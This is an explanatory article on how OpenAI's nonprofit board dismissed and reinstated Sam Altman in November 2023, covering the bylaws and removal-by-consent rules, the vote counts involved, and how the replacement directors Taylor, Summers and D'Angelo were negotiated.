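# How OpenAI's board was rebuilt after November 2023, and who holds the power to choose its directors

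## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., controls the business through a board of directors. On Friday 17 November 2023, that board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and late on the following Tuesday the board agreed to take him back. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

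The employees who wanted Altman back had also asked for new directors, and the settlement added two. The choice of directors had lasting importance because the nonprofit kept control of the business. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, when the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so whoever chooses the Foundation's directors has power over the company too.

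### A charity above a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a tax-exempt Delaware charity. According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, its directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for their plans. OpenAI (2019) said in a March blog post that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission. It therefore created a "capped-profit" company under the charity. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the charity.

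*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes how OpenAI's charity controlled its business through a chain of companies. The charity was the sole member of a small company called OpenAI GP LLC. That company governed OpenAI LP, in which employees and outside investors held stakes, as its general partner. It also managed a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held 49 percent and the charity had a financial interest of 50 percent or less. The board's control therefore came from governing the general partner, which governed everything below it, rather than from the charity owning most of the business.

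This gave the board the authority to hire and dismiss the chief executive. The board could also put the company's entire cash flow back into research, since the general partner had no obligation to make a profit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even at the cost of their stake, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Two rules limited directors' conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and only those without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about payouts.

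A charity has no shareholders to elect and replace its directors, as an ordinary company does. Aprill and colleagues write that OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. An October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) describes those duties as owed to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. A board like this, which owes its legal duty to a stated purpose instead of to owners, is a mission board.

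Such a duty is hard to enforce. The Delaware attorney general can act, but Aprill and colleagues describe the state as "remarkably hands-off" with its nonprofits. A Delaware court could in rare cases authorise someone else to sue. Delaware law also lets a charity's members sue on its behalf, but at OpenAI, as at many Delaware charities, the members were the directors.

### The six directors

On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI:

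- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist

Three did not:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur

OpenAI (2023) described D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as independent directors when it announced the dismissal. An independent director is not an employee and has no tie that could compromise judgment, though organisations differ in who decides this and by what test. OpenAI relied heavily on share ownership, and stressed in the announcement that its independent directors held no equity. Altman could pass that test alone, and Fried and Reiter do count him among the independent directors of the time, even though he was chief executive.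 The test was also easier to meet than it appears, because it could leave out indirect interests. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, but at a trial in 2026 an opposing lawyer challenged that answer because Altman had an indirect interest through another company (Local News Matters, 2026).

The announcement also described a majority of the board as independent. That was true of the four directors who remained after Altman and Brockman left, but only half of the original six were independent if Altman is not counted as independent.

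### From dismissal to return

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every other director except Brockman and learned that he had lost his job and his board seat. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its ability to do its work. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice of the announcement. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned the same day.

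On Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November, Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return while OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board.

By Sunday Murati was working to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees in a memo that it stood by its decision to remove Altman. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company.

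On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the text. The signatories said they might resign and join Microsoft, which had assured them of a position for every OpenAI employee. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board. More than 500 people had signed when the letter first became public. By the end of the day, about 745 of 770 employees had signed; The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747.

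The staff's letter also quoted a remark that one of the directors had made since the dismissal. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, and one director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. The reply was a defensible reading of the charity's purpose, but it did nothing to win over the staff.

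Murati and Sutskever both signed the employees' letter. Sutskever had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were then the only directors still resisting the letter's demands.

Late on Tuesday 21 November in California, already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Altman would return as chief executive, with an "initial board" of Taylor as chair, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at this point. Some days later, Altman and Taylor told staff in messages that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer at board meetings and that the new directors would oversee an independent review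 of what had happened.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

The board gave almost no detail at the time, and the fullest accounts come from testimony in 2026, when Musk, who had left the board in 2018, took Altman and OpenAI to trial. Toner testified that no single event was the cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his worries. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley spoke of repeated crises and of real doubt that the board could trust what Altman told it. Many press accounts from 2023 attributed the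 conflict to safety and the pace of commercial growth. Toner denied that the board had wanted to slow the company down, but concerns about honesty and safety overlap, since directors who cannot rely on what they hear about safety cannot judge whether the company is serving its mission. Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. He testified that he was "not trying to deceive the board", as California Insider reported, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also called it an "incredible betrayal" and, according to Quartz (2026), said the board had offered him little justification beyond the claim that he had not been forthcoming.

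### Who could choose the directors, and why that was not enough

The power to decide who sits on a board, or director selection power, has four parts, and different people can hold them.

- Nominating is proposing a candidate. Anyone can do this informally, as OpenAI's employees did when they named Taylor and Hurd.
- Appointing is the vote that gives a candidate the seat. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, as Fried and Reiter read it, reserved that vote to the sitting directors.
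- Removing is ending a director's service against that person's will. The directors alone held this power too, which is how four of them could take away Altman's seat along with his job.
- Filling vacancies, or leaving them open, sets the size of the board and therefore the number of votes that make a majority. OpenAI's board had eight members in March 2019 and six in November 2023, so by then four votes were enough.

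Neither Microsoft, with 49 percent of the operating company, nor the employees held any of the last three, so they could change the board only by getting the directors to do it. The letter's terms therefore required the directors, whom the staff called incapable of overseeing OpenAI, to choose new colleagues as well as resign. If they had all just resigned, the charity would have had no members left to elect replacements.

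On paper, the board's position was nearly unassailable, yet it gave way in five days. It needed things that only Altman and the people loyal to him could supply, including information. A charity's directors oversee the people who run it, and most of what they know comes from those people. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure, which she had understood as a way to resist pressure from investors, depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. Fried and Reiter note that the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward.

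The board also needed the workforce, because a charity that exists to build safe AI cannot do so without researchers, and Microsoft had offered to employ all of them. How far the employees' letter reflected loyalty to Altman is open to dispute. Employees held stakes in a company with a reported value of $80 billion to $90 billion, and Aprill and colleagues observe that their protest might have meant more had they not stood to profit from it. The board's near-silence about its reasons cannot have helped win them over. But the employees' motives made little difference to the directors' position, since staff who left for the money would have been just as hard to replace.

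Neither Sutskever nor Murati changed sides out of renewed trust in Altman. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said under oath that Altman had at times deceived her and others, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported, but she worked for his return within days of taking his job. In June 2026 she told a conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. Murati had helped reverse the decision she was judging, and Toner has given a less flattering account of her role. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report on the conference, Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realizing that she would decide the outcome.

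Legal scholars disagree about whether the directors had too much power or too little. Fried and Reiter argue that they had too much, since they answered to nobody, nearly wiped out the investors, and may have left OpenAI less safe by their own standards. Aprill and colleagues argue that they had too little, because Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, seemed to be in charge. The record of what happened after Friday afternoon supports the second view. Nobody could outvote the directors, but dismissing a chief executive also requires a successor whom the organisation will follow. The board appointed two in three days. The first signed the letter calling for the board's resignation, and the second wrote that he was "deeply pleased" when Altman came back.

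## The rules by which the board chose and removed its own members

The four directors who dismissed Altman drew their formal power from two short documents, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its bylaws. The certificate, dated 8 December 2015, created the corporation under Delaware law. The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, set the board's procedures. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the charity filed with California's Attorney General, includes both.

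Under the certificate, OpenAI, Inc. has no capital stock and no members. The bylaws nonetheless make every director, and no one else, a member for as long as they serve on the board. The members hold almost every power over the board's make-up, so each director acted in two capacities, overseeing the charity as a director and voting as a member on who the directors were. The number of signatures needed to remove a director depends on this distinction.

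### What the bylaws provided

- Article III, section 1 gives members the exclusive right to elect directors, remove them, set the size of the board and amend the bylaws.
- Article IV, section 2 allows between one and seven directors.
- Article IV, section 3 has members elect directors every year, by a majority of the votes present at a meeting. A director whose year has run out stays until a successor takes the seat.
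- Article IV, section 4 lets members fill a vacancy for the rest of the term. It sets no deadline and does not oblige them to fill it at all.
- Article IV, section 5 lets members remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The board itself can do this only if the certificate permits it, and the 2015 certificate contains no such permission.
- Article IV, sections 7 to 10 govern meetings. The president or any two directors can call one, with 48 hours' notice by telephone or email, or four days' by post. The notice must give the date, place and time but need not mention the business. More than half of the directors in office make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides.

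The one-year term was a weaker check than it appears, because the sitting directors stayed on if the members could not agree on whom to elect. The bylaws also did not stop anyone from voting on a seat in which they had an interest. The article on conflicts covers only contracts and transactions, apart from a general duty to follow the charity's conflict-of-interest policies. As a director and member, Altman could vote on whether the people who supervised him kept their seats.

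The 2016 bylaws may not be the exact text that governed the board in 2023. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2020) lists eight voting directors, one more than those bylaws allowed, so the members had either raised the limit by then or ignored it. OpenAI also amended its certificate in April 2020. The basic allocation of power seems to have stayed the same, since it matches Fried and Reiter's reading of the certificate. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in 2026, concluded that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter, so it is a weak source for a point of law.

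### A self-perpetuating board

In a stock corporation, shareholders elect the directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove any director, with or without cause. Directors generally cannot remove one another, so a director who loses a dispute on the board keeps the seat unless the shareholders decide otherwise. The board can often fill a seat that falls vacant between elections, but the shareholders later vote on the new director.

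OpenAI, Inc. is a nonstock corporation, the usual form for a Delaware charity. Delaware applies broadly the same rules to nonstock corporations as to stock corporations, with members in place of shareholders. In a club with a few thousand members, this produces something close to a shareholder election. At OpenAI the members were the directors, so the directors elected the board. If the certificate is read literally and there were no members, there was still no outside electorate. OpenAI reported in its 2020 tax return that it had no members or stockholders, and that no such people could elect directors, which may mean only that nobody outside the board had a vote. On either reading, the sitting directors chose their own colleagues and successors, which makes this a self-perpetuating board.

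OpenAI's founders had once discussed tying board seats to ownership. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises their emails from September 2017, when they were negotiating over a for-profit company. One draft gave Musk 51.2 percent of the shares. Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk, enough to block any decision, and one each for himself, Altman and Brockman. Musk wanted the right to appoint four directors, which would have let him carry any decision alone on a board of seven.

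Those talks failed. Musk's donations to the charity carried no votes, and he had no right to name a successor when he left the board in February 2018. Two months later Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both Musk and OpenAI who later became a director, emailed him that D'Angelo was in line for the seat.

### Removal by written consent

Press accounts of the dismissal said that a majority of OpenAI's directors could remove any director, at any time, by written consent. But Delaware usually requires the consent of every director when a board acts without a meeting, and OpenAI's bylaws repeat this requirement. Under that rule, directors cannot use written consent to remove a colleague by surprise, because the colleague would have to sign. The nonprofit's board followed the rule in September 2024, when it set out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee in a "Unanimous Written Consent", which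 the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) cites.

The press accounts are still right, because the power to remove a director belonged to the members. Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024) reproduces the provision that lets members of a nonstock corporation act without a meeting, notice or a vote if as many of them sign as would have been needed to pass the motion with everyone present. OpenAI's bylaws contain the same rule. In a group of six that means four signatures, so four directors acting as members could remove the other two before either knew of it.

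In Delaware, a certificate of incorporation outranks bylaws. OpenAI's 2015 certificate rules out members, who could otherwise have removed directors, and does not give the board that power. Read strictly, it would have left nobody able to remove a director. The directors evidently did not understand their documents that way, because they had voted before on whether to remove a colleague. Zilis joined the board in 2020 and had twins with Musk in 2021. According to *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, a press report on Brockman's 2026 testimony, several directors wanted her off the board after they learned that Musk was the father. "We actually had a board vote," Brockman testified. He and Sutskever persuaded the others to let her stay because she helped manage Musk's frustrations with OpenAI.

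Dismissing a chief executive works differently from removing a director. Under Article VI of the bylaws, the board appoints and removes officers without the members. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2023, the day before the announcement, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. Signatures from four of the six directors are not a valid consent of the board. A meeting would have required two days' notice to Altman and Brockman, but Altman learned of the decision only on the Friday call.

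The bylaws offered a way around this in two steps. Acting as members, the four could sign a consent that removed Altman and Brockman as directors. They would then be the whole board, and a second consent with the same four signatures would be unanimous. It is unclear from Field's account whether they did this. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors removed Brockman from the board shortly after firing Altman. If they signed the paperwork in that order, Brockman was still a fifth director when the board fired Altman as chief executive, and the board lacked his signature. Brockman may instead have been removed earlier and heard about it afterward. Sutskever has since testified that the process was rushed, which he blamed on the board's inexperience in such matters.

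### From nine directors to six

The board had nine directors at the start of 2023, and three left that year. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left to avoid conflicts with his investments in AI, Zilis left after Musk launched the rival laboratory xAI, and Hurd left to run for president. Few people outside OpenAI paid attention. After the dismissal, a writer quoted in Tsai (2023) pieced together the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages, and remarked that changes to the board had never been the biggest news about OpenAI.

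The departures lowered the number of people who had to agree before the board could act.

| Directors in office | Signatures needed for members' written consent | Quorum at a meeting | Fewest votes that can carry a motion at a bare quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine (start of 2023) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Six (November 2023) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Five (if Toner alone had left) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Because the board had only six directors, the four who dismissed Altman needed no one else's signature. With nine, they would have needed a fifth signature from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd, none of whom was an obvious recruit. Hoffman was an early backer of the for-profit company, Zilis owed her seat partly to Brockman, and the employees who wanted Altman back named Hurd as a director they would accept.

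They also needed every one of their votes, since a three-to-three split would have left Altman in office. Secrecy mattered because the ordinary 48 hours' notice of a meeting would have given Altman time to win back a single vote. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (2025), Sutskever sent his 52-page memo about Altman only to the three outside directors. He explained that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

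The directors did not fill the three empty seats. Of the six who remained, three worked for OpenAI and three did not. Electing a new director took four votes, whether by written consent or at a meeting that all six attended, so either group could block the other's candidates indefinitely by voting together. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that this is roughly what happened, and that the directors could not agree on new colleagues because they all understood that the next appointments would decide who held a lasting majority.

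Gwern was not on the board and inferred the directors' motives from the number on each side. The two groups were also less united than the argument implies, since Sutskever, an employee, sided with the outsiders in November. But under the rules, any disagreement over a new director naturally left the seat empty. A deadlocked board stayed at six, and no shareholder or outside member could break the tie.

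### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had responded by lying to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). Press accounts from December 2023 had already described one of these alleged lies, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. At the 2026 trial, Toner also spoke of Altman's "manipulation" of board processes.

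Altman has presented the episode as a dispute over a director's conduct. In a public statement in March 2024 that did not name Toner, he wrote that he had believed a former board member was harming OpenAI through some of her actions. He apologised for not handling the situation with more grace and care.

Sutskever's testimony supports part of Altman's account. He called the article a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman, and at least at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to go. This counts against Gwern's description of the article as a mere pretext, since Sutskever, who would soon vote to dismiss Altman, had objected to it too. It does not rebut Toner's accusation, which concerns what Altman told the other directors about one another. Altman could have sincerely objected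 to the article and still have misrepresented his colleagues' views in pursuing his complaint.

The vote count helps explain the accusation. Removing Toner by written consent required four of the six members to sign. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have supplied three signatures, assuming that Brockman agreed and Sutskever did not waver. The fourth had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley, because Toner was very unlikely to sign. If D'Angelo believed that McCauley already wanted Toner out, he would have thought there was a majority without him and that resisting was pointless. A false statement about McCauley's opinion could therefore have helped secure the votes to remove Toner.

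If Toner had left, three of the five remaining directors would have been people who worked for OpenAI. Gwern argued that this would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing sympathetic directors one after another. The count is correct, but the majority required Sutskever's vote, and by mid-November Sutskever was voting to dismiss Altman. If Altman had such a plan, he would have needed to fill the seats within a few weeks.

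The bylaws also let a director resign at any time, so anyone who persuaded Toner to leave would have changed the majority without holding a vote or collecting four signatures.

### Owners, colleagues and the pressure to resign

OpenAI's documents protected the board from investors about as well as documents can. Investors had no vote over the directors and would have struggled to argue in court that the directors owed them anything. In a 2018 term sheet, OpenAI told prospective investors that the duties of the nonprofit's directors "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners", meaning the investors.

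The directors had no comparable protection from each other. A majority could remove any director without giving a reason. A safeguard such as a two-thirds vote would not have helped much if it were only in the bylaws, because a simple majority could amend those first. Because a majority was enough, Toner was exposed to removal in October 2023, and she and three colleagues were able to remove Altman and Brockman that November.

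The rules also did nothing to help a director withstand pressure to resign. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported Toner's complaint that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic during the crisis. The investors' legal position was weak, but directors can spend a great deal of money defeating even a bad lawsuit. The bylaws allowed the charity to pay its directors' legal costs and to insure them, but did not require either. Without a separate agreement, directors who stepped down might therefore have had to depend on the goodwill of their replacements.

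One clause let a director resign with effect from a future event, such as the election of a successor. This made resignation easier to negotiate, because a director could bargain over the successor before giving up a vote. The talks of late November 2023 were about who would replace the departing directors.

After Altman and Brockman lost their seats, the board had four members, and three could act for all of them. Each remaining director's vote therefore carried more weight, even as outsiders pressed the directors to resign. When Sutskever changed sides on 20 November, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had enough votes to remove him, amend the bylaws and fill every empty seat. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats the next day.

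## How the replacement directors were chosen

From Saturday 18 to Tuesday 21 November 2023, the directors who had dismissed Altman negotiated with his supporters over who would replace them. Reporters collected anonymous accounts of these talks at the time. Text messages and sworn testimony became public in 2026 through *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. According to the press accounts, the old directors played a large part in choosing their successors, while the messages show Altman checking names with Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor.

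### Taylor first, Summers last

Bret Taylor was a candidate before the crisis. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, a newsletter article from the week after Altman's return, reported that OpenAI had been looking for directors since three people left the board earlier in 2023. The board had talked to Taylor, but its members could not agree on anyone. This supports Gwern's inference that the board was deadlocked over new members, but it does not confirm the motives he gave.

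Altman's side opened the talks by asking for his reinstatement and the resignation of every director. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported on Sunday 19 November that the directors had agreed in principle to step down but refused to do so officially, and were vetting possible successors. Several of its sources already said that Taylor would be on the new board, and some mentioned a Microsoft executive as a possible addition.

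Accounts differ on whose candidate Taylor was. According to a New York Times reconstruction of the crisis, quoted in the LessWrong post *OpenAI Leaks Confirm the Story*, the old board wanted new members who could control Altman. It encouraged the choice of Taylor, who "quickly won everyone's approval" and agreed to help the two sides negotiate. An unsigned press account on the website Today in the Markets instead lists Taylor among those who rallied to Altman's side, along with Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, and the investor Ron Conway. The employees' letter of 20 November also named Taylor. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the directors had considered Taylor months earlier and Altman's supporters also liked him. He could hardly have become chair without both sides' approval.

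The two sides had agreed on Taylor but not on the rest of the board. OpenAI's executives twice told the directors to resign or everyone would leave, the second time with a deadline of 10 a.m. The directors did not resign either time, and on Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. According to the New York Times, D'Angelo and Altman then spoke to each other to break the impasse, and D'Angelo suggested Larry Summers, an idea Altman liked.

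Summers, by then a professor at Harvard, talked with D'Angelo, Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and others. They asked for his views on AI and management. He asked what had gone wrong at OpenAI and wanted to be sure he could act as a broker. The New York Times reported that adding Summers led Altman to drop his demand for a board seat and accept an independent investigation. The account on Today in the Markets also describes the third seat as the hardest to fill, with many names under discussion. Altman's backers wanted people who would be taken seriously by investors but still seem independent.

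### The text messages of 21 November

On Tuesday morning Altman was texting Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined the thread later. Musk's lawyers used the texts as an exhibit. The first public version hid the names of candidates who were not chosen, but a version showing many of those names came out when Nadella testified in May 2026.

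GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reports that Altman first wrote that the prospects for a board of five were "reasonably positive" and that Shear was talking to the remaining directors. Nadella asked him whether the plan was still Summers, one other person "and you three". Altman confirmed Summers and said the other places were still undecided. The words "you three" suggest that Altman still expected a seat that morning, though it is not clear who the other two were.

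Altman then asked about a person whom GeekWire identified, when the names became public, as Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud. Nadella said no, and Scott wrote "Strong strong no." Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, but dropped the suggestion when Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

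The table below combines names from the thread, the press accounts and the employees' letter, and is probably incomplete. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, counted 14 names from Microsoft alone.

| Candidate | Background | Who proposed them | Objections and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | The old board, according to the New York Times, and the employees' letter | No known objection; became chair |
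| Larry Summers | Former Treasury secretary | D'Angelo, according to the New York Times | Smith thought him too unpredictable; joined |
| Adam D'Angelo | Sitting director | The old board | Altman's side first wanted every director to leave; stayed |
| Sam Altman | Dismissed chief executive | Altman | The old directors refused; no seat in 2023 |
| Will Hurd | Former OpenAI director | The employees' letter | No known objection; not chosen |
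| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | Raised by Altman, it seems; first proposer unknown | Nadella and Scott, over ties to a competitor |
| Bing Gordon | Partner at Kleiner Perkins, former Amazon director | Scott | Nadella, over ties to a competitor |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | No known objection; joined in March 2024 |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella | No known objection; not chosen |
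| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group, Netflix director | Smith | No known objection; not chosen |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith | Scott agreed; not chosen |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Unknown | Scott called her "great"; not chosen |
| Amy Rao, Emilie Choi, Julia Hartz, Ciporra Herman, Maynard Webb, Jeff Weiner | Mostly current or former technology executives | Scott | No known objection; not chosen |
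| Kevin Scott | Microsoft's chief technology officer | Scott, not seriously | Nadella gave the message a thumbs down |

Later that day Altman proposed to the Microsoft executives a smaller board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would be chief executive but not a director, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the dismissal.

Smith thought the plan was too risky. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote, calling Summers smart "but so mercurial." On a three-member board, two votes could dismiss a chief executive, and D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier. Even if Taylor supported Altman, Summers would have the deciding vote.

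Altman replied that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the state of the talks. He added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number to call him that night. In another message, Altman thanked the three executives and said he was excited to reach "a long-term configuration you can really depend on".

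Altman proposed the three-person board in the thread, as GeekWire says, but "id accept it" reads more like a response to someone else's terms than a description of his own idea. That would fit the New York Times account, in which D'Angelo suggested Summers, and the old directors would not let Altman back on the board. Altman may have been telling an ally whose support he needed where the negotiation stood.

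### What the outgoing directors obtained

Sutskever had changed sides on Monday, so D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley negotiated for the old board. Two people with knowledge of the talks, cited in the account on Today in the Markets, said the three acted jointly and secured an independent investigation and assurances that Altman would not rejoin the board.

According to Platformer, Altman's side made three concessions: D'Angelo kept his seat, the departing directors had a say in choosing their successors, and there would be an independent investigation. Altman's side had originally wanted the whole board to leave, and Platformer concluded that he ended up with a worse deal because the directors had held out. Brockman did not get his seat back either, although the reported assurance concerned only Altman.

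In exchange, the directors accepted Altman's return, which reversed their decision. D'Angelo had been one of four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, and he was now the only one of them on a board of three. The unsigned account describes Toner and McCauley as AI safety experts whom people saw as relative outsiders, and D'Angelo as an established figure in Silicon Valley. That may explain why Altman's side could tolerate only D'Angelo, though the account does not give it as the reason.

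The directors still had some bargaining power because Altman's supporters wanted OpenAI intact. If the talks failed, the old board would have kept the company's technology and contracts while the company's staff left. Microsoft had prepared for this over the weekend by setting up the paperwork for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Nadella later confirmed that hiring the whole OpenAI team would have cost about $25 billion. In his deposition he said this "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing the staff to a competitor would have been worse.

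The directors' own alternatives were poor. Before they appointed Shear, they had discussed offering the job to Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and there was talk of merging the two companies. One source said these ideas stayed preliminary, and another denied that the board had approached Anthropic about any deal. Meanwhile, some investors were looking into legal action. Their case was weak, but an employee of one venture firm said the threat "helped them come to the table".

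The terms also had no obvious way to be enforced. The directors who had asked for them were leaving, and an informal assurance could not stop future board members from electing whomever they liked. Two votes on the three-member board would be enough to give Altman his seat back, so the promise about his seat depended on Taylor's and Summers's willingness to honor it.

### Who could appoint and who could refuse

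Only the old board could legally appoint the new directors, and doing so took three of its four remaining votes. Sutskever wanted Altman back, so a deal needed the support of two of the other three directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and it took two of them to block one. By negotiating as a group, the three made it harder for Altman's side to win over two of them separately.

The four also had to approve Altman's return as chief executive. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that the board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate him. It is unclear in what order the directors approved the appointments and resignations, but because D'Angelo stayed, the charity always had at least one member who could vote.

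The directors' vote was the last step in making an appointment. Their choice was limited because several other parties could make an appointment useless by refusing to cooperate.

- Altman could decline to come back. His public statement on 21 November, which Nadella (2023), in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, reproduced, tied his return to "the new board" and to Nadella's support.
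- The employees could leave for Microsoft, as nearly all of them had threatened to do.
- Microsoft could keep its job offers open, and Altman was asking it to approve names.
- The candidates could say no. Summers spoke with both sides before he agreed.

A candidate had to be acceptable to all of these people as well as to the old directors. Each additional party with a veto could only shorten the list. As an illustration, if there were twenty plausible candidates and each of four parties independently accepted half of them, any two parties would agree on about five candidates and all four would agree on about one. The number would be even smaller if the parties wanted opposite things, as Altman and the people who had dismissed him partly did.

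A process like this favours candidates nobody strongly opposes over those who are someone's first choice. Taylor fits that description well. Summers fits it less well because Smith objected to him, but Altman was willing to go ahead, so the objection did not change the result. Greene dropped out of consideration after Nadella and Scott opposed her. Their opposition may not have been the cause, since the board shrank from five seats to three the same day and most of the candidates they liked also dropped out.

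The parties also judged the board as a whole. D'Angelo kept his seat as part of a compromise. His presence reassured the departing directors, and Taylor and Summers together could outvote him, which presumably made him easier for Altman to accept. Altman likewise dropped his claim to a seat once the deal included Summers.

Vetoes had also blocked candidates before the crisis, when the directors could not agree on Taylor or anyone else. Their failure to agree earlier in the year left a seat empty. By 20 November, OpenAI would probably lose its staff if there was no agreement, so everyone involved had a reason to accept someone who had not won consensus before.

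### Why there was no safety specialist

None of the three directors on the initial board specialized in AI safety. OpenAI's charity exists to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and the press had described two of the departing directors as having that expertise. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, MacLellan (2023) quoted Greg Lau, a recruitment consultant who works with boards, as saying that Summers and Taylor would bring order but that OpenAI needed people who really understood AI. Another consultant, Patricia Lenkov, wanted legal and cybersecurity expertise and thought three directors were too few.

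No safety researcher was chosen, possibly because each side could veto the other's candidates. Altman's supporters had just spent four days trying to get Toner off the board, and they might have seen a safety researcher as a replacement for her. Many safety researchers also work for or with Microsoft's competitors, so Nadella might have objected to one for the same reason he objected to Greene and Gordon.

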